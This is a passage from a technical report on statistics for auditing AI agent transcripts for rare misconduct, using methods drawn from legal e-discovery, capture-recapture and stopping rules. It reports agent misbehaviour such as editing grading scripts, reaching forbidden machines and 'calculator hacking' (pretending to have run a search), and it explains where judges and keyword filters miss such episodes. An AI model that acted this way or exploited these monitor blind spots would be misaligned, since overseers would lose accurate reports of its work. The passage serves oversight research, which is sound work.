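where R̂₁ and R̂₀ are the estimated numbers of relevant documents found and missed. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. If the sample contains no missed documents, both R̂₀ and its estimated variance are zero. The formula then gives a recall of 100% with no margin of error.

Webber simulated a range of large collections modelled on the TREC interactive task. The normal method's 95% intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time on average, and in some cases far less often. The method he recommends averaged 95%. It works as follows:

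```
repeat 40,000 times:
    for each stratum:
        draw a plausible number of relevant documents,
        given the sample (beta-binomial, both parameters 0.5)
    recall = relevant documents found / all relevant documents
sort the 40,000 values
report the values at 2.5% and 97.5%
```

The two parameters represent a weak starting assumption about how common relevant documents are, so the estimate allows for some relevant documents in a stratum even when its sample contains none.

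Webber recalculated the intervals for the 2009 interactive task, including the five results that Grossman and Cormack compared with manual review:

| Request | Team | Estimated recall | Normal interval | Webber's interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay deals | Waterloo | 78% | 49% to 107% | 45% to 93% |
| FAS 140 deals | Waterloo | 67% | 54% to 80% | 52% to 77% |
| Financial forecasts | Waterloo | 86% | 83% to 90% | 62% to 88% |
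| Destroying or keeping documents | H5 | 76% | 60% to 93% | 57% to 88% |
| Football and gambling | Waterloo | 76% | 71% to 81% | 69% to 79% |

For financial forecasts, the normal method gives a seven-point range, but Webber's interval extends down to 62%. The methods differ mainly because the sample of messages that no team had submitted contained few or no relevant ones.

Webber notes that a team evaluating its own search has an incentive to use a small sample, because a smaller sample is less likely to reveal a missed document. In the million-document example, a sample of 100 rejected documents has an 82% chance of containing no relevant ones, in which case the team could report 100% recall. If the team also reported a proper interval, the small sample would count against it, because the interval would be very wide.

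When the flagged documents also need checking, Webber suggests drawing about 20% of the sample from them and 80% from the rejects. This split usually makes the recall interval nearly as narrow as possible, though it leaves fewer documents for measuring precision.

### A blind check in the Broiler Chicken case

The United States District Court, N.D. Illinois (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, ordered a validation protocol that checks both the software and the people who read its results. Maura Grossman served as special master, a court-appointed official who helps manage a case. After a technology-assisted review, the party handing over documents had to draw three random samples:

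- 500 documents that the review had marked responsive
- 500 documents that a person had read and marked not responsive
- 2,000 documents that the software had excluded from human review

A lawyer who knew the case then judged all 3,000 documents in one mixed set, without knowing which group a document came from or its earlier label. The other side received a table of the judgements, the recall estimate and copies of the responsive, non-privileged documents that the review had missed.

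To see how the estimate works, suppose reviewers read the 20,000 flagged documents in the example and make some mistakes:

| Group | Size | Responsive in the sample | Estimated responsive documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 8,000 | 450 of 500 | 7,200 |
| Read and marked not responsive | 12,000 | 33 of 500 | 792 |
| Excluded by the software | 980,000 | 4 of 2,000 | 1,960 |

Recall is 7,200 / (7,200 + 792 + 1,960), or 72%. Without the second group, the 792, it would appear to be 79%. The quality check in the Mallinckrodt study left out that group.

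Blinding prevents the lawyer from deferring to the earlier decision. A lawyer who knows the software excluded a document may expect it to be irrelevant and read it less carefully. The lawyer also works for the side whose search is under review, and each missed document lowers that side's estimated recall. In the example, marking one borderline document from the third group as not responsive removes 490 estimated misses and raises recall from 72% to 76%. Mixing the groups also makes it harder to apply a generous standard to documents the review found and a strict one to those it missed. But blinding can't correct a lawyer's mistaken view of what counts as responsive.

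The court described recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but did not make it a required minimum. The two sides also had to consider whether the missed documents were important or merely repeated what the review had found. Not setting a minimum makes sense given how uncertain the estimate is. One more responsive document in the third sample, five instead of four, would have lowered estimated recall from 72% to 69%.

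The protocol has a serious gap because it covers only documents that remain after keyword filtering and assumes that this collection is complete. The court handled search terms separately, through negotiation, and let the requesting side ask for some employees' email to skip the keyword filter. An auditor who copies the protocol for agent transcripts should therefore add a fourth sample, from the transcripts that the first filter discarded.

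In a later order, *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation*, the United States District Court, E.D. Virginia (2020) required a sample of the rejected documents large enough to keep the margin of error on recall within three percentage points, but capped the sample at 2,500 documents. In the million-document example, a three-point margin would take a sample of more than 50,000. Under the order, a sample of 2,500 would be enough, even though it gives a margin of roughly 14 points.

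### How label errors change the estimate

The intervals above assume that the person labelling the sample makes no mistakes. Let s be the share of relevant documents that this person recognises, and e the share of irrelevant documents that the person wrongly marks as relevant. If the search flags N₁ of N documents and finds R₁ of the R relevant ones, then on average

estimated recall ≈ (s · R₁ + e · (N₁ − R₁)) / (s · R + e · (N − R)).

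For the search with 80% recall, this gives:

| Errors by the person labelling the sample | Estimated recall |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Overlooks 30% of all relevant documents | 80% |
| Overlooks 10% of the relevant documents the search found and 40% of those it missed | 86% |
| Wrongly marks 0.2% of irrelevant documents as relevant | 67% |
| Wrongly marks 1% of irrelevant documents as relevant | 41% |

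If reviewers overlook the same share of relevant documents among those the search found and those it missed, the error cancels out and doesn't affect estimated recall. The estimate is too high if the documents the search missed are also harder for a person to recognise as relevant. This seems likely for agent misconduct, since both a search and a tired reviewer can miss an edit that the agent made without comment.

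False alarms do more damage, as they did at TREC. A second person can remove most of the false alarms in an elusion sample by rereading the documents marked relevant, but this can only raise estimated recall, so they should also reread some of the documents marked irrelevant.

In TREC's 2010 task for trained systems, three people judged each sampled document and the majority decided. If each person wrongly marks 1% of irrelevant documents as relevant and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong on only about 0.03% of them. Estimated recall in the example would then rise from 41% to 78%, with three times as much reading. But people often make the same mistake, especially when the guidelines are unclear, so the real improvement would be smaller.

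### Rules for stopping active learning

Reviewers who use continuous active learning have to decide when to stop reading. Some stopping rules use only the labels that the review produces anyway, but these rules don't guarantee any level of recall.

The knee method looks for a sharp drop in the rate at which reviewers find relevant documents. It plots the number found against the number read, finds the bend in the curve, and computes

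ρ = (relevant documents per document read before the bend) / (relevant documents per document read after it).

Once reviewers have read at least 1,000 documents and found 150 relevant ones, they stop when ρ reaches 6. With fewer than 150, the required ratio is higher. In the example, 40% of the first 20,000 documents are relevant. If the rate then drops to 5%, ρ is about 8, and the reviewers stop soon after the bend with recall just above 80%. The risk is that the classifier has run out of only one kind of relevant document.

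The Quant rule, which Yang and colleagues propose, uses the classifier's estimated probability pᵢ that each document is relevant:

recall ≈ (sum of pᵢ over the documents read) / (sum of pᵢ over all documents).

The review stops when this estimate reaches the target. A more cautious version, QuantCI, waits until the lower end of a 95% interval reaches the target. Both depend on the probabilities being accurate. On topics that were hard to classify, the classifier gave most unread documents too low a probability, so Quant tended to stop too early. On easy topics, Quant tended to stop too late.

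Yang and colleagues tested these rules on 45 categories of Reuters news, with ten runs each. For a target of 90% recall, the root mean squared error was about 17 percentage points for the knee method and 14 for QuantCI. The knee method was designed for a target of 70%, but it had the lowest cost of any rule at 90%, 2.4 times that of stopping at the ideal moment. QuantCI cost 3.4 times the ideal.

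The target method does offer a guarantee. Someone reads random documents until they find ten relevant ones, and the review continues until it has independently found the same ten. If one document in 100 is relevant, this means reading about 1,000 extra documents. Cormack and Grossman, who proposed the method, calculated that it gives 95% confidence of at least 70% recall, and Lewis and colleagues show that the true recall figure is slightly over 74%. But the method depends on all ten labels being correct. If one of the ten documents is actually irrelevant, the classifier may rank it near the bottom, and the reviewers may have to read most of the collection to reach it.

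### Checking a sample until it passes

In many reviews, the team checks estimated recall after every batch and stops the first time the estimate reaches the target. Lewis and colleagues show that this invalidates the statistical guarantee on recall, because the team is more likely to stop when chance has made the estimate too high. They call the problem sequential bias.

Suppose the control set contains 30 relevant documents, the target is 80% recall, and reviewers stop when they find the 24th. Recall measured on the control set is then exactly 80%, but true recall averages 24/31, or 77%, and has a 61% chance of being below 80%. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for the reviewers' decision to stop when the estimate reached the target.

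Drawing a new sample after each failure can be worse. In one common procedure, reviewers check a random sample of rejected documents and stop if none are relevant. Otherwise they add the sample to the training data, continue the search and test a new sample. A search with 80% recall has a 36% chance of passing this test with a sample of 500 documents. If the extra work hardly improves recall, its chance of passing at least one of three tests is 74%. A report that mentions only the last test will make the search look much better than it is.

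Lewis and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the stopping point in advance. Their QBCB rule (short for quantile binomial confidence bound) takes a random sample with r relevant documents and stops when the review has found j of them. For a recall target t and 95% confidence, j is the smallest whole number for which

Σ C(r, k) · tᵏ · (1 − t)ʳ⁻ᵏ ≥ 0.95, summed over k from 0 to j − 1.

The sum is the chance that fewer than j of the r documents come before the point where the review reaches its target. If fewer than j do, a review that waits for the jth will reach the target. For 80% recall, the rule gives:

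| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the review must find | Share | Sample size if 1% are relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% | 1,400 |
| 22 | 21 | 95% | 2,200 |
| 30 | 28 | 93% | 3,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 5,000 |
| 158 | 135 | 85% | 15,800 |
| 457 | 380 | 83% | 45,700 |

A larger sample lets the review stop closer to its target, which can save more reading than the extra sampling adds. In one Reuters category, the longest of 100 simulated reviews took 14 times as much reading when the sample had 14 relevant documents as when it had 30. But for articles about Algeria, the smallest sample led to the least reading. Relevant articles were so rare that a random sample contained about 410 irrelevant articles for each relevant one, and the classifier quickly found all the relevant ones. Lewis and colleagues treat recall above the target as wasted money, but an auditor looking for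 serious incidents will usually welcome it.

Another solution is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, as *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains. The auditor can therefore check the interval after every label and stop at any time, whereas an ordinary 95% interval is valid only for a sample size chosen beforehand. The intervals in a confidence sequence are usually wider than an ordinary interval for the same sample.

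*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) builds such sequences for checking labels and extends them to recall. For each possible value m, the method keeps a running product and multiplies it after each new observation Z by

1 + λ · (Z − m),

where the method chooses λ before seeing Z. If m is the true value, these factors average 1, and the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A product that grows very large is therefore strong evidence against m. A second product, with a minus sign before λ, tests for errors in the other direction. This suits an auditor who keeps sampling the results of a finished search. If the search itself continues, recall changes between checks, and the auditor can't treat all the labels as evidence about one fixed value.

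### Stopping rules from 2025 and 2026

Bin-Hezam and Stevenson (2025), in *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method*, trained a system called GRLStop to choose when to stop reviewing. GRLStop divides a ranked collection into 100 batches. After each batch, it uses the number of relevant documents reviewers have found so far and the number a classifier predicts in the rest to decide whether to continue. During training, it receives the highest reward for stopping exactly at the target.

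With a target of 90%, GRLStop's average recall ranged from 84% to 95% across six test collections, and reviewers read at most about 7% of each collection. However, it missed the target on many individual topics. It reached 90% recall on 94% of the topics in Jeb Bush's email, but on only 64% of the Reuters topics and one of the two Enron topics. When the target was to find every relevant document, it succeeded on 36% to 77% of topics, depending on the collection. A version whose reward favoured recall reached the 90% target on at least 82% of topics in every collection, but reviewers had to read up to 20% of the documents. These success rates may not hold for a new collection.

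Other new rules drop the recall target. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, stop when the studies found so far are enough to answer a medical question, such as whether a diagnostic test detects more than 75% of cases. Their better rule stops once the estimate is at least one margin of error away from the threshold. On 135 questions about this detection rate, it gave the same answer as the full evidence 93% of the time, while saving 74% of the reading and finding only 42% of the relevant studies. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) also weighs the effort of more reading against the expected benefit to the final decision.

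Such rules could help an evaluator who wants to know whether a model cheats on more than 5% of its tasks, provided the evaluator draws the transcripts at random. Sampling from the top of a ranked list would overestimate the rate, because the most suspicious runs come first. The rules don't suit an auditor who has to find every serious incident, since an evaluator can correctly judge how often a model cheats without reading most of the cases.

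## Estimating recall when episodes are very rare

An auditor who has to find every serious episode also needs to know how many the search missed, and random sampling is almost useless for this when episodes are very rare. Suppose a developer has 10 million transcripts, 200 of which contain an episode. A search flags 10,000 transcripts, and people read them all and confirm 150 episodes. Recall is 75%, but the auditor can't tell, because the other 50 episodes are among the 9.99 million transcripts the search did not flag. A random sample of 3,000 of those has a 98.5% chance of containing no episodes.

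The auditor can sample more heavily from transcripts that a model scores highly, plant known episodes, compare two searches, or check the search against a separate record such as network logs. All four methods save a lot of reading, but each relies on an assumption about the undiscovered episodes.

### False alarms at one episode in 50,000

The auditor might instead have a language-model judge read every transcript. A judge with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would flag 0.95 × 200 = 190 transcripts with an episode and 0.05 × 9,999,800 = 499,990 without one. About one flag in 2,600 would be correct. At 15 minutes per transcript, checking all the flagged transcripts would take 125,000 hours, or more than 60 years of full-time work for one person.

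With recall still at 95%, a lower false-positive rate gives these results:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 499,990 | 0.04% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 66% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 95% |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) does the same calculation for software that detects break-ins on a computer network. Its imaginary network produces a million log records a day, and two intrusions affect ten records each, which gives the same prevalence of one in 50,000. If the software caught every intrusion and had a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be real. Lowering its recall to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%, but raising the false-positive rate to one in 1,000 instead would reduce it to about 2%. Axelsson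 expected people to ignore the alarms at that rate.

Low precision can result from a weak detector as well as from low prevalence. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that look for invented citations in papers. If 2% of citations were invented, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms. That precision of 4% is only twice the prevalence, so the model was about twice as likely to flag an invented citation as a genuine one.

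A second judge could check what the first one flagged. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 25,000 false alarms and 180 episodes would remain. A third judge would leave about 1,250 false alarms and 171 episodes. But judges that read the same text often make the same mistakes, so the reduction in false alarms would probably be smaller.

### When a sample contains no misses

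Let p be the share of rejected transcripts that contain an episode. The chance that n random rejects contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) / n.

ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/n. Multiplying it by the 9.99 million rejects gives the largest number of missed episodes that the sample can't rule out.

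| Rejects read without finding an episode | Missed episodes, at most | Recall, at least | Chance of this result if the search missed 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10,000 | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| 30,000 | 1,000 | 13% | 86% |
| 200,000 | 150 | 50% | 37% |
| 600,000 | 50 | 75% | 5% |

To support a claim of 75% recall, the auditor would have to read about 600,000 rejects, which would take 150,000 hours, and find no episodes. The test would probably fail even though the claim is true. If the rejects contained 50 missed episodes, a sample that large would include three on average. A search that had missed only eight would pass 62% of the time.

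A random sample from the whole collection is no better. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give the variance of the recall estimate as

Var ≈ recall · (1 − recall) / (n · prevalence).

If recall is 75%, estimating it with a standard error of five percentage points would require a sample of 3.75 million transcripts, or about 2.7 million after correcting for the sample being such a large part of the collection.

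*FOMO* (2021), a paper on legal discovery, uses the zero-hit equation to argue that missed documents rarely contain a new topic. It finds the largest share of documents a topic could make up and still have a 5% chance of being absent from those found. Multiplying that 5% by the chance that the topic appears among the missed documents gives 2.63% in the paper's example, and about 3% for 150 found episodes and 50 missed ones. The calculation assumes that the missed documents have the same mix of topics as the found ones. That may not hold for agent misconduct, since a search can miss an episode precisely because it is a new kind.

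### How common is it, and did we find every one?

An auditor may want to know how common a behaviour is or whether a search found every case. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes estimating the statistics of rare events from exploring the events themselves. If a search found 150 episodes and the auditor learned that the collection contained 200, they could calculate the search's recall as 75%, but they still wouldn't know where the other 50 were.

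For common behaviours, even a poor judge can give a good estimate of prevalence. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian tendencies in language models, corrects its judge's counts with the formula

prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

In the example, the judge flags 5.0018% of transcripts, and the formula correctly gives 0.002%, or 200 episodes. But the auditor has to know the false-positive rate extremely precisely. If the auditor believes it is 5%, the estimate rises to about 1,300 episodes when the true rate is 5.01% and falls to about −900 when it is 4.99%.

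Before releasing a model, developers also estimate how often it will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had the new model write another. The predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour correlated strongly, but the worst prediction for GPT-5.4, for "calculator hacking", was too low by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

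The researchers also calculated how common an unknown kind of misbehaviour must be for their audit to detect it. They assumed that the audit would detect anything that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. Allowing for up to ten unknown kinds and a 5% overall risk of missing any of them, they got a threshold of about one in 35,000 conversations. Misconduct as rare as the episodes in the example falls just below this threshold, since the sample would contain 14 cases on average and have an 11% chance of containing fewer than ten. Their evidence that the audit detects such misbehaviour comes from one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking. For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million would have less than a 10% chance of containing even one case.

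Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, avoid such huge samples by making the failure more common. They compare a base model with a version trained to be safer, then change the probability of each next token:

log p_α = log p_base + α · (log p_base − log p_safer) − log Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the safer model, 0 gives the base model, and higher values push further away from the safety training. In one example, the model had to compare secret passwords without leaking information through timing. Two thousand attempts with each of the two original models typically produced no failures, but at α = 4.5 the model failed 124 times in 1,024. The researchers then used the token probabilities of those failures to calculate how fast the failure rate changes with α, and extrapolated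 back to the original models. Across 41 tests, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate from direct counting.

The method needs about 1,000 labelled attempts for failures as rare as one in 100,000, plus access to both models' token probabilities. A developer could use it to check whether safety training had made a failure rarer, but it can't help an auditor find the missing 50 episodes, because it produces new failures and doesn't search old transcripts.

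### Sampling where a model's score is high

Marchant and Rubinstein's method is more likely to sample episodes with a high model score. As in stratified sampling, each sampled episode counts as 1/π episodes, where π is its chance of selection. After each batch of labels, the method updates its estimate of where the positives are and adjusts the selection chances for the next batch.

A judge that only answers yes or no wouldn't help much here. Even if it flagged 95% of the missed episodes, an auditor who read 3,000 of its roughly 500,000 flags would have only about a 25% chance of finding a missed episode. The auditor needs a score that concentrates the missed episodes in a much smaller set.

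Suppose a better model ranks all the rejects, and 40 of the 50 missed episodes are in its top 10,000. The auditor reads 2,500 of those and 500 of the other 9.98 million rejects. The first sample typically contains ten episodes and the second none. Each of the ten counts as four because the auditor read a quarter of the top 10,000, so the auditor estimates 40 misses and a recall of 79%. Chance variation in the first sample alone would put the estimated recall between roughly 70% and 88%.

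The sample from the second group almost always contains no episodes, but the zero-hit bound still allows about 60,000 missed episodes in that group. In one audit out of 2,000, the 500 sampled transcripts will include one of the group's ten episodes. That episode will count as 19,960 episodes, and estimated recall will fall below 1%. The estimate is correct on average over many audits, but a single audit gives almost no information about episodes that the model scores low.

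Marchant and Rubinstein prove that their estimates converge to the true value if every item that could matter keeps some chance of selection and the weights don't vary too much. They also suggest mixing in random draws so that the labels can be used for other measures later. The random draws also limit the weights, but not nearly enough here. If a tenth of 3,000 draws were random, a single hit could still count for about 33,000 transcripts.

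In their experiments, score-based sampling worked much better than random sampling when positives were scarce. On one set of paired records, with about 1,075 non-matches for every match, random and stratified sampling estimated F1 with at least ten times the mean squared error of score-based sampling. However, even the rarest positives they tested made up about one item in 3,400, roughly 15 times the prevalence in the example.

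Reichherzer and colleagues found a related weakness in reweighting failures from their amplified model. Reweighting worked well when failures took a single form, but the estimate could be far off when failures took several forms and the amplified model didn't produce all of them. An auditor's estimate could be off for the same reason if their model recognises only announced cheating and misses silent edits.

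### Planting known episodes

The auditor can also add transcripts with known episodes to the collection and count how many the search finds. If it finds s of S planted episodes, then

recall ≈ s / S, and total real episodes ≈ (real episodes found) · S / s.

If the search finds 75 of 100 planted episodes and 150 real ones, the auditor estimates 75% recall, with a 95% interval from about 65% to 83%, and 200 real episodes in total. The auditor doesn't have to read any rejected transcripts, and the recall interval doesn't get wider when real episodes are rarer.

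Software engineers have used this idea since 1972, when Harlan Mills proposed adding artificial defects to a program before testing it. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, by Briand, El Emam and colleagues, reports the main objection, from John Musa and others, that artificial defects are much easier to find than real ones. If the search in the example found 95 of the planted episodes because they were obvious, the auditor would estimate that the search had missed eight real episodes instead of 50.

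Researchers who create transcripts of artificial misconduct try to keep it realistic. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* sometimes used a system prompt to make an agent misbehave, then removed the prompt from the transcript given to the scanner. It changed the tasks as little as possible and made up to three variants of each violation per benchmark. Variety matters because 100 near-copies of one episode test the search on only one kind of misconduct.

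*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used 500 artificial transcripts from a system called STRIDE. One language model writes a transcript, another judges whether it looks real, and the system revises it until it passes. The transcripts contain realistic tool errors and recoveries, but the misconduct in them is blatant, such as an agent copying out a model's weights. Transcripts that look real can therefore still contain episodes that are too easy to find for estimating recall.

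Realistic tool output is also hard to fake. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare real coding runs with runs in which a language model had simulated the tools' responses. GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model could also use the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

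Incidents that the auditor already knows about make more realistic tests than artificial examples, and Anthropic checked whether its own search found such incidents again. But known incidents tend to be the easiest to discover. Neither known incidents nor artificial examples can test the search on a kind of misconduct that nobody has thought of.

### Capture–recapture between two searches

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and fishing again. If a third of the second catch has marks, they infer that the first catch was about a third of the population. For searches that find n₁ and n₂ episodes, with m in common, the same reasoning gives

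total ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m.

In the example, suppose the 150 episodes came from a keyword search that found 90 and a learned search that found 120, with 60 in common. The learned search found 60 of the keyword search's 90 episodes, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all episodes, the total would be 90 × 120 / 60 = 180. The auditor would then estimate that both searches missed 30 episodes and that their combined recall was 83%.

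The true total is 200. The formula assumes that the two searches find episodes independently. Independent searches would have had 54 episodes in common on average, but these had 60. The six extra shared episodes reduce the estimated number of misses from 50 to 30. The usual 95% interval for the total runs from about 161 to 198, which excludes the true value.

This can happen even if the two searches don't influence each other. Suppose 180 episodes involve a recognisable command or an open admission, and each search independently finds some of them. Another 20 look like ordinary work, and both searches miss them all. The formula gives an estimate of 180, although the true total is 200. If 2,000 episodes looked like ordinary work, the searches would still find 90 and 120 with 60 in common, and the estimate would still be 180.

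*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) shows that this problem is general. Models that fit the observed overlaps equally well can imply totals that differ by any amount, and the data can't show which is right. The paper recommends giving no estimate unless there is good reason to accept the assumption about the unseen cases.

Tests on software documents with known defects show the same bias. Briand and colleagues used reports from NASA professionals who had inspected requirements documents separately. The estimates were usually too low, and with fewer than four inspectors none of the formulas was accurate enough. With four or five, the best formulas, which allowed for some defects being harder to find than others, had a median error of 5% to 16%. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in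 Software Inspections* that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults.

An auditor could therefore run four or five different searches and use a formula that allows for some episodes being harder to find than others. One such formula, by Anne Chao, estimates the number of missed episodes as about f₁² / (2f₂), where f₁ is the number of episodes that exactly one search found and f₂ is the number that exactly two found. If many episodes turned up in only one search, others probably turned up in none. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* applies this idea to an ensemble of classifiers to decide when reviewers can stop, and reports good results in simulations. But classifiers trained on the same labels may all miss the same episodes.

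Starting a learned search from keyword matches also makes the two searches overlap too much. Disease registers have the same problem. *Legionnaires’ disease*, a study of case reporting in Belgium, compared official notifications with a list from microbiologists who were also required to notify cases. The study warns that such overlap makes the estimated total too low and the reporting look too complete. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because you need a third to check whether the other two depend on each other. More sources don't always give a clear estimate, though. In *Incidence and Geographical Variation of Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS) in Southern Germany*, the estimated share of missing cases ranged from 15.8% to 35.7%, depending on the formula and the sources.

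The formula can also overestimate the total if the keyword search mostly finds commands and the learned search mostly finds descriptions, because the two will then have few episodes in common. An auditor who wants a cautious estimate might prefer an overestimate, but can't tell from the two lists alone which way the bias goes.

The method sometimes works well. Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland (2022), in *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, used it to estimate deaths at work in Norway from 2000 to 2003. The labour inspectorate had recorded 171 deaths and the mortality register 141, and 98 deaths were in both. The formula gives 246, which implies that 32 deaths were in neither register. Two further registers, of compensation and insurance claims, contained exactly 32 more. Pairing the inspectorate's records with the compensation register gave 265, so the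 method isn't always that exact. Some deaths may also be missing from all four registers.

### Checking against an independent record

The Norwegian registers drew on employers, doctors and people claiming compensation, so they missed deaths for different reasons. Keyword search and learned search use the same transcripts, so both can miss episodes that the transcript describes misleadingly or leaves out. Network logs, billing records or complaints from outsiders can reveal these episodes.

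The auditor should first list the episodes that appear in the other record, without looking at the search results. The next step is to match each one to a transcript by time, account or network address and see whether the search had found it. If K is the number of episodes on the list and k the number that the search found, then

recall on the recorded episodes = k / K.

Suppose the network logs record an agent connecting to a computer it wasn't supposed to reach in 40 of the 200 episodes, and the search had found 28 of those 40. Recall on these episodes is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 54% to 83%. The auditor now has the 12 episodes the search missed, which brings the total found to 162 of 200 and recall to 81%. Those 12 can help improve the search, but the auditor then needs a new list of episodes to test it.

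The 70% applies only to misconduct that leaves a trace in the network logs. An agent that edits its grading script may never connect to anything outside, so the search could miss every such edit without changing this figure. The logs also produce false alarms, which can outnumber the real episodes when there are millions of legitimate connections. A record from outside the developer helps. METR traced messages back to the transcripts that had produced them, without needing a search to flag those transcripts first.

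For some kinds of misconduct, a separate record can replace the search. If the software that runs the agent computes a checksum of the grading files before and after each run, a changed checksum reveals any edit that is still there at the end, whatever command the agent used. This comparison would detect the wildcard edit and the reworded edit from the earlier example without flagging the refusal or the backup. But the developer has to set it up before the runs, because an auditor usually can't reconstruct the files from the transcripts later.

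## Labelled tests on agent transcripts

A checksum catches only the misconduct that a developer prepared for, so auditors still have to search transcripts. Researchers have begun to test such searches on transcripts that people have labelled. The tests below mostly measure language-model judges, and none scores a keyword search and a learned search on the same labels. The best judges found roughly 80% to 98% of the labelled misbehaviour at a false-positive rate of 5%, but some judges found less than half of the flaws they were looking for. Using rules to select which actions a judge would read cut the cost by about two thirds and lost about one detection in ten.

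### Replacing three keywords with a judge

Dubois and colleagues gave up on keywords when they looked for agents that had refused to do hacking exercises. Their three search terms missed refusals in other words, so they wrote a judge prompt with four categories:

- no refusal
- partial refusal, where the agent objects but still makes real progress
- indirect refusal, where it avoids the task without saying so
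- critical refusal, where it never attempts the task

On 400 labelled transcripts, the judge detected refusals with an F1 of 0.998 and chose the right category 99% of the time.

This doesn't show how much better the judge was, because the researchers never scored the keywords on the same 400 transcripts. Three terms are also a weak baseline, since the paper lists other phrases that signal a refusal, such as "I cannot". Refusals must have been common in the sample, because an ordinary F1 of 0.998 on 400 transcripts requires exactly one error and at least 200 correctly identified refusals. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge would find one refusal among thousands of transcripts. It's also unclear which model produced the score, since the paper names GPT-5 as the judge in one sentence and attributes the result to Claude Sonnet 4 in the next.

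The same researchers kept a regular expression for detecting missing software. It searches only the tools' output for "command not found" and returns the command that failed. The command line prints that error in much the same words every time.

### Rules that decide what the judge reads

Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, measured the effect of using rules to filter an agent's actions before a judge sees them. They replayed runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark that gives agents workplace tasks and simulated colleagues, some of whom press the agent to do something unsafe. A rule could match a type of action, a regular expression in a command, or a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and later sending something out. When a rule matched, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the action together with the recent part of the run and labelled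 it benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flagged the run.

The test set had 81 unsafe runs and 68 safe ones:

| Set-up | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Judge calls per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads every action | 81.5% (66) | 11.8% (8) | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Untuned rules, then judge | 37.0% (30) | 13.2% (9) | 6.64 | 34,000 |
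| Tuned rules, then judge | 72.8% (59) | 5.9% (4) | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The untuned version had one broad rule, which passed any action that could change something or send information out. To tune it, a language model studied the failures on 80 other runs and proposed new rules over five rounds. The researchers kept a proposal if it raised

J = detection rate − false-positive rate − 0.1 · (token cost / original token cost).

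The tuning changed the judge's prompt as well as the rules, so the rise from 37.0% to 72.8% may not come from better rules alone. The untuned rule sent the judge 6.64 actions per run, not far below the 8.15 with no filter, so skipped actions probably explain only part of its poor result. The researchers don't report a run with the tuned prompt and the original rule, which would have separated the two effects.

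With the tuned filter, the judge missed ten unsafe runs that it caught when it read everything. In five of them, the rules had skipped the decisive action: a software upgrade, a Python call that wasn't on the keyword list, a final report, and two browser clicks that the log recorded as element numbers without the button text. In the other five, the judge read the relevant actions but was too lenient. The totals imply that the filtered version also caught three runs that the full audit missed. Skipped actions lowered recall by about six percentage points, a modest loss given that the filter reduced token use by 69%.

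An auditor looking for rare episodes would need to change J, because it gives a percentage point of false positives the same weight as a point of missed detections. That's reasonable when half the runs are unsafe, but when episodes are very rare, one extra point of false positives can add far more false alarms than there are real cases. The false-positive rate was also unstable. On a separate validation set of 74 runs, it was 24.2%, four times the rate on the test set.

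The labels probably made the task easier as well. The researchers kept only runs on which an automatic checker and a GPT-4.1 judge agreed, and they excluded unsafe actions that an agent attempted but didn't complete. They also simulated two attacks on systems of several agents, one to obtain a secret key and one to destroy a data store. With and without the filter, the judge caught all 20 attack runs and flagged none of the 20 harmless ones. The harmless runs lacked legitimate but sensitive operations, the usual cause of false alarms.

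### How METR found its labelled cases

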